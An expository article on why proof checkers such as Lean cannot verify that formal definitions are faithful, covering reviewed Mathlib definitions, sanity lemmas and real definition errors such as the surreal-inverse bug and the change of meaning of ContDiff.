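# Reviewed library definitions and sanity lemmas as safeguards against wrong formal definitions

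## What a proof checker leaves unchecked

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs mechanically. Mathematicians use proof assistants to confirm long or contested arguments, and engineers use them to verify chips and software. An accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms it uses, but not that those definitions mean what their names suggest. For example, a definition named "prime" may cover the wrong numbers, and the program will still accept valid proofs about it. Reviewed library definitions and sanity lemmas are two safeguards against this kind of error.

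Dozens of proof assistants exist. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) lists HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL and Coq (now Rocq) among the four prominent in mathematics. Leonardo de Moura launched a younger one, Lean, at Microsoft Research in 2013, and its first official release followed in June 2014, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*. Lean's main library, Mathlib, is a shared collection of definitions and theorems, and people review each contribution before adding it.

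Lean's users rarely write out every logical step. They call tactics, small programs that look for a proof and produce it in Lean's core language. A separate and much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that proof step by step. Lean's manual describes the kernel as doing nothing except checking, so a bug in a tactic may waste time but does not threaten the soundness of the system. Kernels have bugs too. A release note in the Lean Language Reference reports one that let a malicious program obtain a proof of a falsehood. But even a kernel without bugs does not protect against a wrong definition.

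### Definition, statement, proof

A few lines of Lean contain all three.

```lean
def MyPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

theorem myPrime_one : MyPrime 1 :=
  fun d h => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp h)
```

The first two lines define `MyPrime`, a property of a natural number n: every d that divides n is either 1 or n. (The symbol ∣ means "divides", ∨ means "or", and the natural numbers ℕ start at 0 in Lean.) The next line states `MyPrime 1`, the claim that 1 has this property. Everything after the last `:=` is the proof. Lean processes the whole statement before the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Theorems* chapter explains that this order prevents a change in the proof from accidentally altering the statement.

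The kernel checks whether a proof establishes its statement. There is no corresponding check for a definition, because a definition only gives a name to an expression and leaves nothing to prove. Lean checks only that the definition is well formed and has the right type, so an author who declares a number but supplies an equation gets an error message.

This reasonably worries newcomers. In *definitions are not proved*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, rzeta0 (2024) asked whether a definition might contradict the axioms or another definition. Ilmārs Cīrulis answered that definitions are just names for things, and that naming cannot contradict anything. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Definitions* chapter, a definition adds a name that stands for a term, and the kernel may replace the name with the term. Replacing `MyPrime` with "every d that divides n is 1 or n" throughout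 any proof that uses it gives a proof of the same fact without the name. So any contradiction that followed with the definition in place would also have followed without it.

A definition that refers to itself can introduce a contradiction. If Lean accepted a function with f(n) = f(n) + 1 as an ordinary definition, subtracting f(n) from both sides would give 0 = 1. Lean therefore either requires a proof that the recursion terminates or hides the function's body from the kernel.

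An axiom is a claim that the user assumes without proof, and Lean cannot check whether it is consistent with the rest of the system. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter shows how a single false axiom yields a proof that 2 = 5. *Design*, an early note on Lean, explains that adding axioms can make a consistent system inconsistent, while adding definitions and theorems cannot.

A wrong definition can be free of logical errors and still define something other than what was intended. A formal definition or statement is *faithful* if it means what the informal one was meant to mean. The kernel can't check faithfulness, because faithfulness is a relation between a formal text and an idea, and the kernel has access only to the text.

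### One missing clause

`MyPrime` is not faithful because it omits the requirement that a prime number be at least 2. It includes only the other part of the usual definition, that the number's only divisors are 1 and itself. This mistake is easy to make, since many people would explain a prime in conversation as "a number you can divide only by 1 and itself".

The two definitions differ only at 1. The only divisor of 1 is 1, so every divisor of 1 is "1 or n", and 1 satisfies `MyPrime`. Zero does not, because 2 divides 0 (2 × 0 = 0) and 2 is neither 1 nor 0. From 2 upwards, the missing clause, 2 ≤ n, holds automatically, so the definitions agree. `MyPrime` therefore holds of 1 and the primes. Mathlib includes the missing clause. Its theorem `Nat.prime_def` establishes that p is prime exactly when 2 ≤ p and every m that divides p is 1 or p.

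The theorem that every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes remains true when the definition admits one extra number. Every true prime is also a `MyPrime` number, so any factorization that worked before still works.

Unique factorization fails with `MyPrime` because it counts 1 as prime. Both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3 are then factorizations of 6 into "primes", and adding more 1s gives infinitely many others. The theorem that a number has only one prime factorization, apart from the order of the factors, is therefore false under this definition, and Lean would accept a proof of its negation.

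Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved, is the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. With `MyPrime` it becomes a weaker claim. The equation 4 = 3 + 1 now counts, and so does n = (n − 1) + 1 for every even n such that n − 1 is prime: 6, 8, 12, 14, 18 and infinitely many more. The original conjecture implies the new one. There is no evident way back, since a proof of the new claim would leave open whether some even n, with n − 1 prime, fails to be a sum of two genuine primes. (In a factorization one can simply delete the 1s. In a sum one cannot.)

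A wrong definition can make a theorem easier or harder to satisfy, depending on how the theorem uses it. `MyPrime` is too broad, so claims that suitable primes *exist* become easier to satisfy, while claims about *all* primes or all factorizations become harder to satisfy and may become false. A definition that is too narrow does the opposite.

### Four things that can happen to a theorem

A theorem that relies on a wrong definition can become **trivial**. A standard lemma on the way to prime factorization is that every number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. Under `MyPrime`, which counts 1 as prime, the proof takes one line because 1 divides everything. The lemma's wording is the same, but it no longer has any content. In the chat thread that rzeta0 began, Daniel Weber gave a deliberately extreme example, a definition named `GoldbachConjecture` whose body is 1 + 1 = 2, which Lean accepts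 with a one-word proof.

A wrong definition can make a theorem **vacuous**, meaning true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Suppose an author means to define a prime as a number n with 2 ≤ n whose every divisor equals 1 or n, but types "and" for "or". Every divisor must then equal both 1 and n. Since 1 divides every number, this forces n = 1, which contradicts 2 ≤ n, so no number is prime under this definition. One can then prove both that every prime greater than 2 is odd and that every prime greater than 2 is even, without contradiction, because there are no primes.

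It can become **false**, as unique factorization did.

A wrong definition can also turn the intended statement into **a different true claim**. The existence of factorizations into `MyPrime` numbers is a harmless example. A more serious one would be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture with `MyPrime` in the statement, which would establish a true, new and probably very hard theorem other than Goldbach's conjecture.

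This last effect is the hardest to notice, because the other three tend to leave traces. Someone trying to prove a false theorem gets stuck and may find the counterexample. A trivial theorem has a suspiciously short proof, and a vacuous one can't be applied to any actual object. A different true claim need not give any such sign, since its proof can have the expected length, use the expected methods and apply to real cases. Even testing the statement on examples may not help. The two versions of Goldbach's conjecture both hold for 4, 6, 8, 10 and as many further even numbers as anyone cares to check. The error shows only when someone compares the definition with the concept or happens to test it on the number 1.

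### What remains to trust after the kernel accepts

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) separated the question "Is it a theorem?", which a machine can answer, from "What theorem is it?", which a machine cannot, because answering it means comparing the formal statement with an informal one. According to Pollack, the reader needs to read only the assumptions, the statement, and the definitions the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions, and can skip the rest of the formal proof, including its lemmas and auxiliary definitions.

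Checking a definition can mean reading through surprisingly many layers of other definitions. Mathlib defines `Nat.Prime p` as `Irreducible p`, a general notion from algebra, which in turn rests on multiplication and on what it means for an element to have an inverse. Most readers can skip these layers because the theorem `Nat.prime_def` connects the algebraic definition to the schoolbook one. But a hostile or careless author can change what a statement means at any level. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* page warns that a user can override the standard definitions of the natural numbers and their operations, and then prove something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but has a different meaning.

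The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The most basic are the blue double check marks that appear in the editor beside a finished theorem. They indicate that Lean has interpreted the statement using the notation and definitions in the file and its imports, and that the kernel has accepted a proof from the definitions, theorems and axioms declared there. According to the manual, the marks are meaningful if the reader believes that the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning, and trusts the imported libraries' authors to have checked the same of their own theorems.

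The stricter checks address dangers other than wrong definitions. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a proof depends on, which exposes unfinished parts, and `lean4checker` runs the stored proofs through the kernel again. The manual repeats its condition about intended meaning for both. The strictest tool, `comparator`, is for proofs that may be actively deceptive, and the manual includes unreviewed proofs by AI systems in this category. The user writes the statement in a trusted "challenge" file, and `comparator` confirms, in isolation from the suspect code, that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. This prevents a prover from substituting a different theorem, but it doesn't detect a wrong definition such as `MyPrime` in the user's own challenge file.

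Some technical assumptions also remain. A list by Mario Carneiro, which *Trust* reproduces, includes the assumptions that Lean's logic is sound, that the user's text is translated correctly into the core language, and that the hardware works. Independent checkers can reduce several of these risks. The Lean Language Reference gives only one remedy for doubts about what a theorem means. The reader must carefully investigate the statement and "all referenced definitions", with particular attention to custom notation and to type classes, which Lean uses to work out what a symbol such as + or ≤ refers to in a given place. Practitioners put this check first. When Bogdan Grechuk (2025) asked how to verify independently a claimed proof from Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean, Yaël Dillies first suggested checking the statement and all definitions leading up to it.

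The two safeguards are ways of doing that investigation. One is to take the definition from a reviewed library, where other people have already compared it with the concept and many later theorems use it. The Lean community reports that Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis, and asks for confirmation by a Lean expert when a claimed theorem has no statement in Mathlib. Pollack imagined that once mathematicians had accepted formal definitions for the basic notions and stated everything new in terms of them, the question of what a formula means would no longer arise. The other safeguard is for definitions that no library has. The person writing the definition proves sanity lemmas, small facts that should hold if the definition captures the intended concept. For primes, two obvious candidates are that 0 is not prime and that 1 is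 not prime, which Mathlib contains as `Nat.not_prime_zero` and `Nat.not_prime_one`. Whoever wrote `MyPrime` could prove the lemma about 0 but not the lemma about 1.

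## How a library definition is reviewed, and which errors got through

To add `MyPrime` to Mathlib, its author opens a pull request, a set of edits for the maintainers to consider merging into the shared library. Mathlib's contribution guide advises people to discuss their plans on the community's chat server before and during the work. A whole new theory should normally cover material that mathematics departments teach or study. It should also fall within the interests of the maintainers, who must keep the code working as Lean changes. Other work can go into a separate repository that imports Mathlib. Mathlib's reviewers don't check the definitions there, so a project that builds on Mathlib may still depend on definitions that nobody outside the project has read.

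### Automated checks

A new pull request triggers automated tests, and the maintainers merge only code that passes them. The merged library must compile without errors and contain no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. `MyPrime` is well formed, so it would compile.

Other programs, called linters, check for breaches of the library's conventions. According to Mathlib's *Pull Request Review Guide*, a linter named `docBlame` should ensure that every definition has a docstring, a short description in words that accompanies the code. A style linter finds misplaced line breaks and similar faults. Heikkilä (2022), in *linter error*, ran into a linter that flags definitions declared as lemmas. `MyPrime` has no docstring, so `docBlame` would flag it. Adding the docstring "a number whose only divisors are 1 and itself" would remove the warning.

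All of these programs check form. In *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, Rute (2025) asked whether any automated check confirms that a theorem's statement is the expected one. Yury Kudryashov answered that no such check exists because Mathlib has nothing to compare the statement with. Rute thought the library's meticulous human review was its best safeguard.

### Human review and the merge

Anyone may review a Mathlib pull request. A group of designated reviewers can recommend one for merging, and a maintainer always gives the final approval. Maintainers often look first at pull requests labelled "easy", but according to Mathlib's guide, one that adds or changes a definition generally doesn't qualify for that label. In September 2025, just under 2,000 pull requests were open. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can help with reviewing, describes review as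 the recent bottleneck in Mathlib's growth.

The review guide arranges its questions roughly from easy to hard: style, documentation, location, possible improvements, and fit with the rest of the library. It marks one question, whether a new definition is the best way to formalize the concept, as "very difficult!". Its only general advice on that question is to avoid dependent types, which are types that depend on a value, such as "lists of length n". Mathlib therefore defines a vector of length n as an ordinary list together with a proof that its length is n. Following this advice makes a definition easier to use but has little to do with whether it is faithful.

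Reviewers come closest to checking faithfulness when they read the docstring. The linter only checks that a docstring exists, so reviewers should make sure that it describes the definition accurately. This would not reveal the error in `MyPrime`, because the docstring and the code omit the same clause. A reviewer would have to compare both with the concept of a prime number, or ask whether the library already has the material in some form, which is another question on the list. The library does have it, as `Nat.Prime`. The guide also encourages authors to cite the literature they are formalizing, which lets reviewers compare the code with the printed definition.

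Reviewers also ask whether a new definition comes with lemmas about it. Later proofs normally use these lemmas, called the definition's API, instead of unfolding the definition. The guide allows them to be "just those generated by `@[simps]`", a command that makes Lean write out simple consequences of a definition. Such lemmas restate parts of the definition, so they hold even if it does not match the intended concept.

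Mathlib allows code written with AI tools, but contributors must state in the pull request which tools they used and how, and must understand and vouch for all the code they submit. The label `LLM-generated` is for pull requests with a substantial amount of AI-written code. The disclosure helps reviewers because AI tools make different mistakes from people. According to a March 2026 judgment in the contribution guide, AI-written code falls far short of Mathlib's standards for generality, integration with the rest of the library, and maintainability. A definition could meet all of these standards and still be unfaithful, so the contributor's duty to understand the code matters more for catching wrong definitions.

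After a maintainer approves the change, a program called bors builds the library with it and merges it. The definition can still change later, since a refactor (a reorganization of existing code) may replace it outright. In *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, a discussion that Chow (2025) began, Johan Commelin wrote that making such changes immediately had served the library well by keeping it coherent. Oliver Nash explained the problem with keeping several equivalent definitions. If a lemma has five assumptions and each has two equivalent wordings, there are 32 versions, and a user who needs a particular one may have only a 3% chance of finding it. Mathlib does keep some related definitions together, with theorems connecting them. But a user can't count on an old definition staying available, and its name is sometimes kept but given a new meaning.

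### What reading, lemmas and use can catch

People may trust a merged definition because experts have read it, because someone has proved the right theorems about it, or because many later developments use it. These checks catch different errors, and a definition may have had only one of them.

An expert who reads a definition can notice a missing clause, a wrong inequality or a departure from the cited source. The expert compares the formal text directly with the concept and doesn't have to guess beforehand where the error might be. Reading works less well when every line looks right and the error comes from how the lines interact.

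A function is Cⁿ if it has n successive derivatives and they are all continuous. Textbooks define this one derivative at a time, usually for functions on a whole space. *Higher Order Differential Calculus in Mathlib* (Gouëzel, 2025) shows that this definition can fail for functions on a smaller set, which a library needs for shapes with edges. Take the function f(x, y) = x on a horizontal line in the plane. Only horizontal movement counts along that line, so the map (u, v) ↦ u + αv is a derivative of f for every number α. Lean has to pick one derivative at each point, and it may pick different values of α at neighbouring points. The chosen derivative may then be discontinuous, so nobody can prove that f is even C¹, although f is linear.

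Many experts would approve that definition on reading it, because it is the one in their textbooks. The fault shows up when someone tries to prove that continuous linear functions are Cⁿ. Each lemma proved about a definition rules out every rival definition for which the lemma is false. A characterization theorem shows that only one notion has the listed properties, so it rules out every rival that is not equivalent.

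Gouëzel's final definition comes with several supporting theorems. One is that a Cⁿ function is also Cᵐ for every smaller m. This would fail under another plausible definition, in which the top level of smoothness means "analytic" (equal near each point to a convergent power series). In some infinite-dimensional spaces with missing limit points, a function can be analytic at a point without being C¹ there. Another theorem recovers the textbook's step from n derivatives to n + 1, in a form that also works on smaller sets.

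A sanity lemma catches an error in a definition only if the error makes the lemma false. Whoever wrote `MyPrime` could prove that 0 is not prime and that every number above 1 has a prime factorization, and both results would look reassuring despite the error in the definition.

Later developments that use a definition test it without anyone having to design a test. Someone needs the definition to have a certain property, can't prove it, and looks for the reason. Gouëzel reports that between 2019 and 2025, the definition of Cⁿ functions had to change whenever someone could not implement an application. The definition is now used in manifold theory, Fourier analysis and the theory of distributions, and he considers it stable.

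This test is strong for a central definition because people use the definition in two ways. Some prove that their own example satisfies it, and they get stuck if it is too narrow. Others derive consequences from an object that satisfies it, and they get stuck if it is too broad. If both groups have used a definition for years, it is unlikely to be wrong in the cases they care about. A rarely used definition may not have had users of either kind. It compiles with every new version of the library, but that shows only that it is still well formed.

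The number of uses can mislead, though. A thousand theorems about functions on the whole plane don't show how a definition behaves on a horizontal line. Any number of theorems about the existence of factorizations could use `MyPrime` before someone tried to prove that factorizations are unique.

### An inverse that was not an inverse

In July 2024 Mathlib contained a plainly wrong definition concerning the surreal numbers, John Conway's number system that includes the real numbers along with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. A surreal number is written {L | R}, where L and R are collections of numbers constructed earlier, and it is the simplest number greater than everything in L and less than everything in R. For instance, 0 is { | }, 1 is {0 | }, and 1/2 is {0 | 1}.

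Conway gave a formula for 1/x when x is positive. It builds up the left and right collections of the inverse step by step, and a typical step takes a number y already in the left collection and adds

(1 + (xᴿ − x) · y) / xᴿ,

where xᴿ is a member of the right collection of x. Similar steps divide by members of x's left collection, so one has to leave out any that are zero or negative.

Hwa (2024) explained in *Surreal inverse formula in mathlib4 is incorrect* that the Lean code discarded some members of x's left collection too early. It passed the shortened collection to the part of the program that carries out the steps, which reconstructed x from it, so the x in the formula was sometimes a different number. Hwa's example was 1/2, or {0 | 1}. Without the 0 it becomes { | 1}, which is 0.

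The only member of the right collection of 1/2 is 1, so the correct step takes y to 1 + y/2. Starting from 0, it produces 1, 3/2, 7/4 and so on, and the simplest number above all of these is 2, the correct inverse of 1/2. With 0 in place of 1/2, the step takes y to 1 + y. It then produces 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the simplest number above all of these is ω, so the library's inverse of 1/2 was infinite.

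Hwa found the error while trying to prove that the formula gives a multiplicative inverse. Mario Carneiro asked whether anyone had proved this already, and nobody had. Hwa submitted a correction the same day. Carneiro and Junyan Xu preferred to merge the corrected definition with the proof. Xu thought the definition might contain further bugs that only the proof would uncover. Two days after reporting the error, Hwa had a pull request with the proof.

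Nobody in the discussion said how long the error had stood or listed what depended on the definition. The definition had no characterizing lemma to establish that it gave an inverse, so later work had no such result to build on. Apparently no user needed x · (1/x) = 1 either, so the only check was reading the definition. A reader could miss the error because the typical step looks much the same in Lean as in Conway's book, and the mistake is in which x the program supplies to it. Calculating just the inverse of 1/2 would have revealed the error.

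### When "smooth" came to mean "analytic"

In Mathlib, `ContDiff ℝ n f` means that f is Cⁿ on a whole space, over the real numbers. Until late 2024, n could be a natural number or ∞, where ∞ means that f is *smooth*, or has derivatives of every order. Lean uses the symbol ⊤ for the largest element of an ordered collection, so ⊤ stood for ∞ at the time.

In September 2024, *Integrate analytic functions in the smooth hierarchy* (Gouëzel, 2024) proposed extending Mathlib's smoothness scale with a value above ∞, called ω, for analytic functions. The old definition was correct but awkward for the theory of Lie groups (groups that are also smooth shapes) over number systems other than the real and complex numbers. Much of that theory relies on two derivatives giving the same result in either order. Over the real and complex numbers, this holds for every C² function. Over the p-adic numbers, which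 number theorists use, it can fail even for smooth functions but holds for analytic ones. With a single scale running up to ω, Mathlib could state each theorem once for all these systems.

Since the change, ω is the largest exponent, so `ContDiff ℝ ⊤ f` now means that f is analytic, where it used to mean that f is smooth. The standard example of a smooth function that is not analytic is the function equal to e^(−1/x²) for x ≠ 0 and to 0 at x = 0. All its derivatives at 0 are zero, so its power series there is zero, but the function is nonzero everywhere else.

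The effect on an existing theorem depends on where the expression occurs. If `ContDiff ℝ ⊤ f` is the conclusion, the theorem is now stronger, and the old proof may fail. If it is an assumption, the theorem now covers fewer functions, but its proof may well still compile, because every function that satisfies the new condition is also smooth. An author who had proved a theorem about all smooth functions could update Mathlib, see no error message, and end up with a theorem about only analytic functions.

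Gouëzel spent more than two months on preparatory pull requests, and the final one still added 895 lines and removed 630, because everything that depended on the definition had to change at once. He opened it for review on 27 November 2024, and two days later Kudryashov cleared him to merge it. On 2 December Michael Stoll reported that a line in one of his projects no longer compiled after an update. Lean no longer accepted 2 where a lemma expected a number of the form n + 1, and the lemma's conclusion had an extra clause about analytic functions. Writing 1 + 1 for 2 and adjusting for the extra clause repaired the line. Kudryashov attributed the trouble with 2 to a generalization of the lemma that he had suggested during review. The next day, in *Extend manifold smoothness*, Gouëzel (2024) presented another large change, which would merge Mathlib's separate notions of smooth and analytic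 manifold.

The old meaning of ⊤ could have lasted at most about five years, since Gouëzel began the work on Cⁿ functions in 2019. An earlier commit, Mathlib's *feat(analysic/calculus/times_cont_diff): add times_cont_diff_within_at*, had already modified the definition "a little bit" to prepare for manifolds. At an intermediate stage, Mathlib's documentation listed ω as the exponent for analytic functions but warned that it was still equivalent to ∞, so anyone who wrote ω to mean "analytic" got "smooth" instead.

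### A name that moved to another concept

The same project changed the meaning of `AnalyticOn`. Mathlib had two notions of a function being analytic on a set s. The stricter one, then called `AnalyticOn`, required the function to agree with a power series in a full neighbourhood of each point of s, including nearby points outside s. The looser one, `AnalyticWithinOn`, depended only on the function's values on s.

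For example, a function that equals 1 on the interval from 0 to 1 and 0 everywhere else satisfies the looser condition, because it is constant on the interval. It fails the stricter one because it jumps at both ends.

Both definitions were correct, but the names were misleading. Mathlib's `ContinuousOn` and `DifferentiableOn` depend only on a function's values on the set `s`, so a user would expect the same of `AnalyticOn`. Gouëzel called the arrangement mostly a historical accident. Contributors had adopted the stricter notion because it seemed natural, and later realized that it didn't work for defining analytic manifolds. On 26 September 2024, Gouëzel submitted a pull request that renamed the stricter notion `AnalyticOnNhd` and gave the name `AnalyticOn` to the looser one. Commelin approved it within minutes.

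The effect on old theorems here is the opposite of the effect with `ContDiff`. `AnalyticOn` is now a weaker condition, so a theorem that assumes it is now stronger, while a theorem that concludes it is weaker and may still compile, so the change can go unnoticed.

The renaming came up after Kudryashov noticed that the name `AnalyticWithinOn` did not match those of the other properties. He also noticed that its docstring mentioned two sets, s and t, when the definition used only t. Gouëzel corrected the docstring the same day. The error was harmless, but it had reached the library even though comparing docstrings with definitions is one of the reviewers' tasks.

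### Wrong, or only too general?

People can also disagree about whether a definition is wrong. A manifold is a space that looks like flat space up close, like the surface of a sphere. To allow edges and corners, Mathlib specifies a "model with corners", the flat shape that small pieces of the manifold should resemble, such as a half-plane or a quadrant. Most textbooks name particular shapes, but Mathlib's definition lists minimal properties that a shape must have, and contributors have added to the list when a theorem needed more. Rothgang called the resulting definition wrong in *Fixing the definition of models with corners*.

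One complaint was that a complex manifold might not count as a real manifold under Mathlib's definition, although in ordinary mathematics it always does. The definition requires the shape to be wide enough at each point for derivatives to be unique. A region of the complex plane that narrows to a sharp cusp meets this requirement over the complex numbers but not over the real numbers. There is only one direction to move in from the tip. Its complex multiples fill the plane, so complex derivatives are unique there, but its real multiples fill only a line, so real derivatives are not.

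One participant believed that the definition also admitted the Koch snowflake, a region with an infinitely jagged fractal boundary, as a smooth manifold. Gouëzel at first doubted that changing the definition would gain anything beyond dealing with the complex case, and wanted to see a theorem for which it mattered. He later gave a reason himself, based on how distance is measured. In a comb whose teeth have length 1 and crowd closer and closer to one particular tooth, the tips of two teeth may be very close together, but a path inside the comb from one tip to the other has to go along one tooth and back along the other, a distance of about 2. Measuring distance along paths would then give a different notion of nearness from the space's original one. He favoured requiring the shape to be convex in the real and complex cases, which excludes the comb. Another option was to keep the general definition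 for the many theorems that could share it, and to assume convexity separately where a proof needs it.

The extra shapes that the manifold definition allows, such as snowflakes and combs, do no harm to a theorem about *all* manifolds, because its proof covers the ordinary ones too. A theorem that some manifold with a given property *exists* would need more care, because the example might be a snowflake. The extra shapes also hinder new theorems, and work on Riemannian manifolds, which carry a notion of distance, was waiting for a decision. The definition of the surreal inverse was much more seriously wrong, since it gave the wrong answer even for 1/2.

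### How far to rely on review, and why to record the version

A definition can pass review and still be wrong, even when it transcribes a formula from a well-known book. Anyone relying on an obscure Mathlib definition should look for a theorem that would be false if the definition were wrong, such as x · (1/x) = 1 for an inverse. If the library has no such theorem, the definition deserves about as much suspicion as a new one. The heavily used definitions above had milder problems: a confusing name, an application they could not support, and a few shapes that should have been excluded.

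Four cases are too few to give an error rate. They were found largely because someone wanted to use the definition, so an error in an unused definition could go unnoticed. All four also come from Mathlib, so they don't show whether definitions are better or worse in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of developments for the proof assistant Isabelle that is also refereed.

Definitions can also change meaning, and better reviewing would not prevent this, since the reviewers of `ContDiff` and `AnalyticOn` knew what they were approving. The remedy is to record which version of the library a project used. In the Archive of Formal Proofs, the entries on the main site match the current stable release of Isabelle and do not change, while the maintainers update a separate development version. Mathlib's contributors merge changes continually, so a note such as "Mathlib, autumn 2024" would not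 show which of several meanings `ContDiff` had. A project should keep the exact revision, which Lean's build tool stores in `lake-manifest.json`.

A project can still build after moving to a newer revision of the library even if some of its theorems have changed meaning, so someone has to reread the statements whose definitions have changed. A sanity lemma in the project can help detect such changes. For example, a proof that the function built from e^(−1/x²) satisfies `ContDiff ℝ ⊤` would have failed when the project updated past the change.

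## Choosing between a library definition and a new one

A definition that reviewers have judged correct can still be the wrong one for a particular theorem, so whoever states the theorem has to check that it fits. It makes sense to search the library first, then read any candidate definition and compare its conventions and edge cases with the intended concept. If no single definition fits, a short combination of existing ones often will. An entirely new definition is the last resort, because nobody has yet reviewed it, used it or proved anything about it.

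### Searching, and reading past the name

Mathlib had about 135,000 definitions and 283,000 theorems in 2026, according to *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*. The lecture treats finding the right name as a skill on a par with proving. Search tools help people who know a concept but not its name. LeanSearch, for example, lists library entries with plain-language descriptions, and it labels natural-number subtraction "truncated". A label like that should prompt the user to read the definition itself rather than rely on the description.

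Mathlib has both `Nat.Prime` and `Prime`, the general notion from algebra, which requires that p be nonzero, have no inverse, and divide a product only if it divides one of the factors. The two agree on the natural numbers, but in the integers −3 is also `Prime`. If someone states Goldbach's conjecture for integers using `Prime`, then 8 = 11 + (−3) counts as a solution, and the conjecture becomes the weaker claim that every even number above 2 is a sum or a difference of two ordinary primes. Mathlib's reviewers were right to accept `Prime`, since algebraists want −3 to be prime, but it is the wrong definition for stating Goldbach's conjecture over the integers.

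*Documenting lean pitfalls* (Voss, 2025) collects traps of this sort, including the distance on `Fin n → ℝ`, Lean's type for lists of n real numbers. With n = 2, this type looks like the plane, but Mathlib defines the distance between two points as the larger of their horizontal and vertical differences, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) are 1 apart instead of √2.

This can turn a hard problem into an easy one. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find how many colours the plane needs if no two points at distance 1 may share a colour. With ordinary distance, mathematicians did not rule out four colours until 2018. With Mathlib's distance on `Fin 2 → ℝ`, the answer is exactly four. The corners of a unit square are all at distance 1 from each other, so they need four colours, and four are enough to colour the plane if the squares of a unit grid are coloured in a repeating two-by-two pattern. For ordinary distance,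 Mathlib has `EuclideanSpace`.

### Default values

A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, including inputs where the informal function is undefined. In Mathlib, 1/0 = 0. On the natural numbers, 2 − 5 = 0, because the naturals include no negative numbers, and 7/2 = 3, because division rounds down.

These default values don't make the library inconsistent. The theorem that x · (1/x) = 1 requires x ≠ 0, so nobody can apply it to 0 to derive 0 = 1. Hillel Wayne, who defends 1/0 = 0 as valid mathematics, adds that a convention that suits a theorem prover may not suit a programming language. A program that silently returns 0 may carry on with a meaningless result. In a proof, anyone who wants to cancel a divisor must first show that it isn't zero.

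One participant in *Division and Mod by 0*, a discussion among Rocq users, goes further and argues that proofs with such extended functions are not weaker than conventional ones, because a formula proved in Rocq for all inputs holds for the ordinary inputs as well as for zero. For example, the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c still holds when c = 0, since both sides are then 0, so Mathlib can state it without the hypothesis c ≠ 0.

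That argument works for formulas that hold everywhere, but it doesn't cover statements that a default value can make true. "Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Mathlib, with x = 0. Similarly, for natural numbers a and b, the equation a − b = 0 means a ≤ b, so an author who writes it to mean a = b has written a much weaker statement.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public repository of mathematical problems stated in Lean, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025, and records several errors of this kind. One contributor tried to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd by requiring `f.coeff i` to be odd for every natural number i. Mathlib's `coeff` returns 0 for every power above the polynomial's degree, and 0 is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any theorem with it as a hypothesis was vacuously true. The corrected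 definition requires odd coefficients only for i up to the degree.

The type of the numbers matters too. Suppose a solver must fill in the value of 1/2 · 2. The rational number 1 makes the equation true, but so does the natural number 0, because Lean then interprets the whole equation in the natural numbers, where 1/2 is 0. The repository prevents this by declaring the answer's type in advance.

One can check a statement for default values by asking whether the variables in each subtraction, division, root, logarithm or similar operation can take values for which the informal function is undefined. If they can, the author can add a hypothesis such as b ≤ a, or avoid the operation by writing a = b + c instead of a − b = c. Moving from the natural numbers to the integers also fixes subtraction, but it may change the meaning of another word in the statement, as in Goldbach's conjecture.

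### One word for several concepts

In the discussion of Mathlib as a source of definitions, Chow distinguished concepts with several provably equivalent definitions, where a poor choice only makes the proofs longer, from words that mathematicians use for inequivalent concepts, where a poor choice changes the theorem. Alex Meiburg gave "graph", "tree" and "polygon" as examples of words with many inequivalent meanings, and David Roberts counted at least three meanings of "proper map".

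The choice of definition can change the answer to a problem. Mathlib's `SimpleGraph`, for example, allows at most one edge between two points. In Euler's problem of the seven bridges of Königsberg, no walk crosses every bridge exactly once. Two of the pairs of land masses had two bridges between them, and a `SimpleGraph` would merge each double connection into one edge, leaving five edges instead of seven. A connected graph has a walk that crosses each edge exactly once if and only if at most two points have an odd number of edges. With seven edges, all four land masses have an odd number, but with five, only two do, so the `SimpleGraph` version has such a walk.

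"Tree" is worse, because people seldom add an adjective to show which kind they mean. If trees of the same shape are counted once, three points form one tree in graph theory, two trees with a marked root, and five binary trees with distinct left and right branches. A theorem that counts trees can be true or false depending on which definition its author picked.

Fourier analysis breaks a function, periodic or more general, into waves, and authors put the factor 2π in different places. Chow gave this as an example where a single convention would be welcome. Mathlib's Fourier transform has 2π in the exponent, so the total of |f|² is the same before and after the transform. The common alternative has no 2π in the exponent and no factor in front, and the two totals then differ by a factor of 2π. Someone who copies an inequality from a paper that uses the alternative and states it with Mathlib's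 transform may get the constant wrong, even though both definitions are standard. A quick way to check which convention a definition follows is to apply it to the constant function 1 or to a bell curve whose transform is known.

Kevin Buzzard thought it made sense for Mathlib to become a canonical source for every definition in use. James Hanson objected that Mathlib often departs from normal usage for technical reasons. It defines groups written with multiplication separately from groups written with addition, so the real numbers under addition are formally an "additive group" and not a "group". It also has two notions of the dual of a Banach space, whereas analysts think of one object with several topologies. Hanson described his complaints as philosophical and aesthetic, and accepted that people can formalize mathematics in Lean perfectly well.

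An author working in constructive mathematics, or in classical mathematics without the axiom of choice, may need a new definition of a concept that Mathlib defines correctly for everyone else. Hanson pointed out in the discussion that Mathlib can't easily accommodate either setting. Chow gave the example of the continuum hypothesis, which has formulations that are equivalent if one assumes the axiom of choice but not otherwise.

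### Combining library definitions

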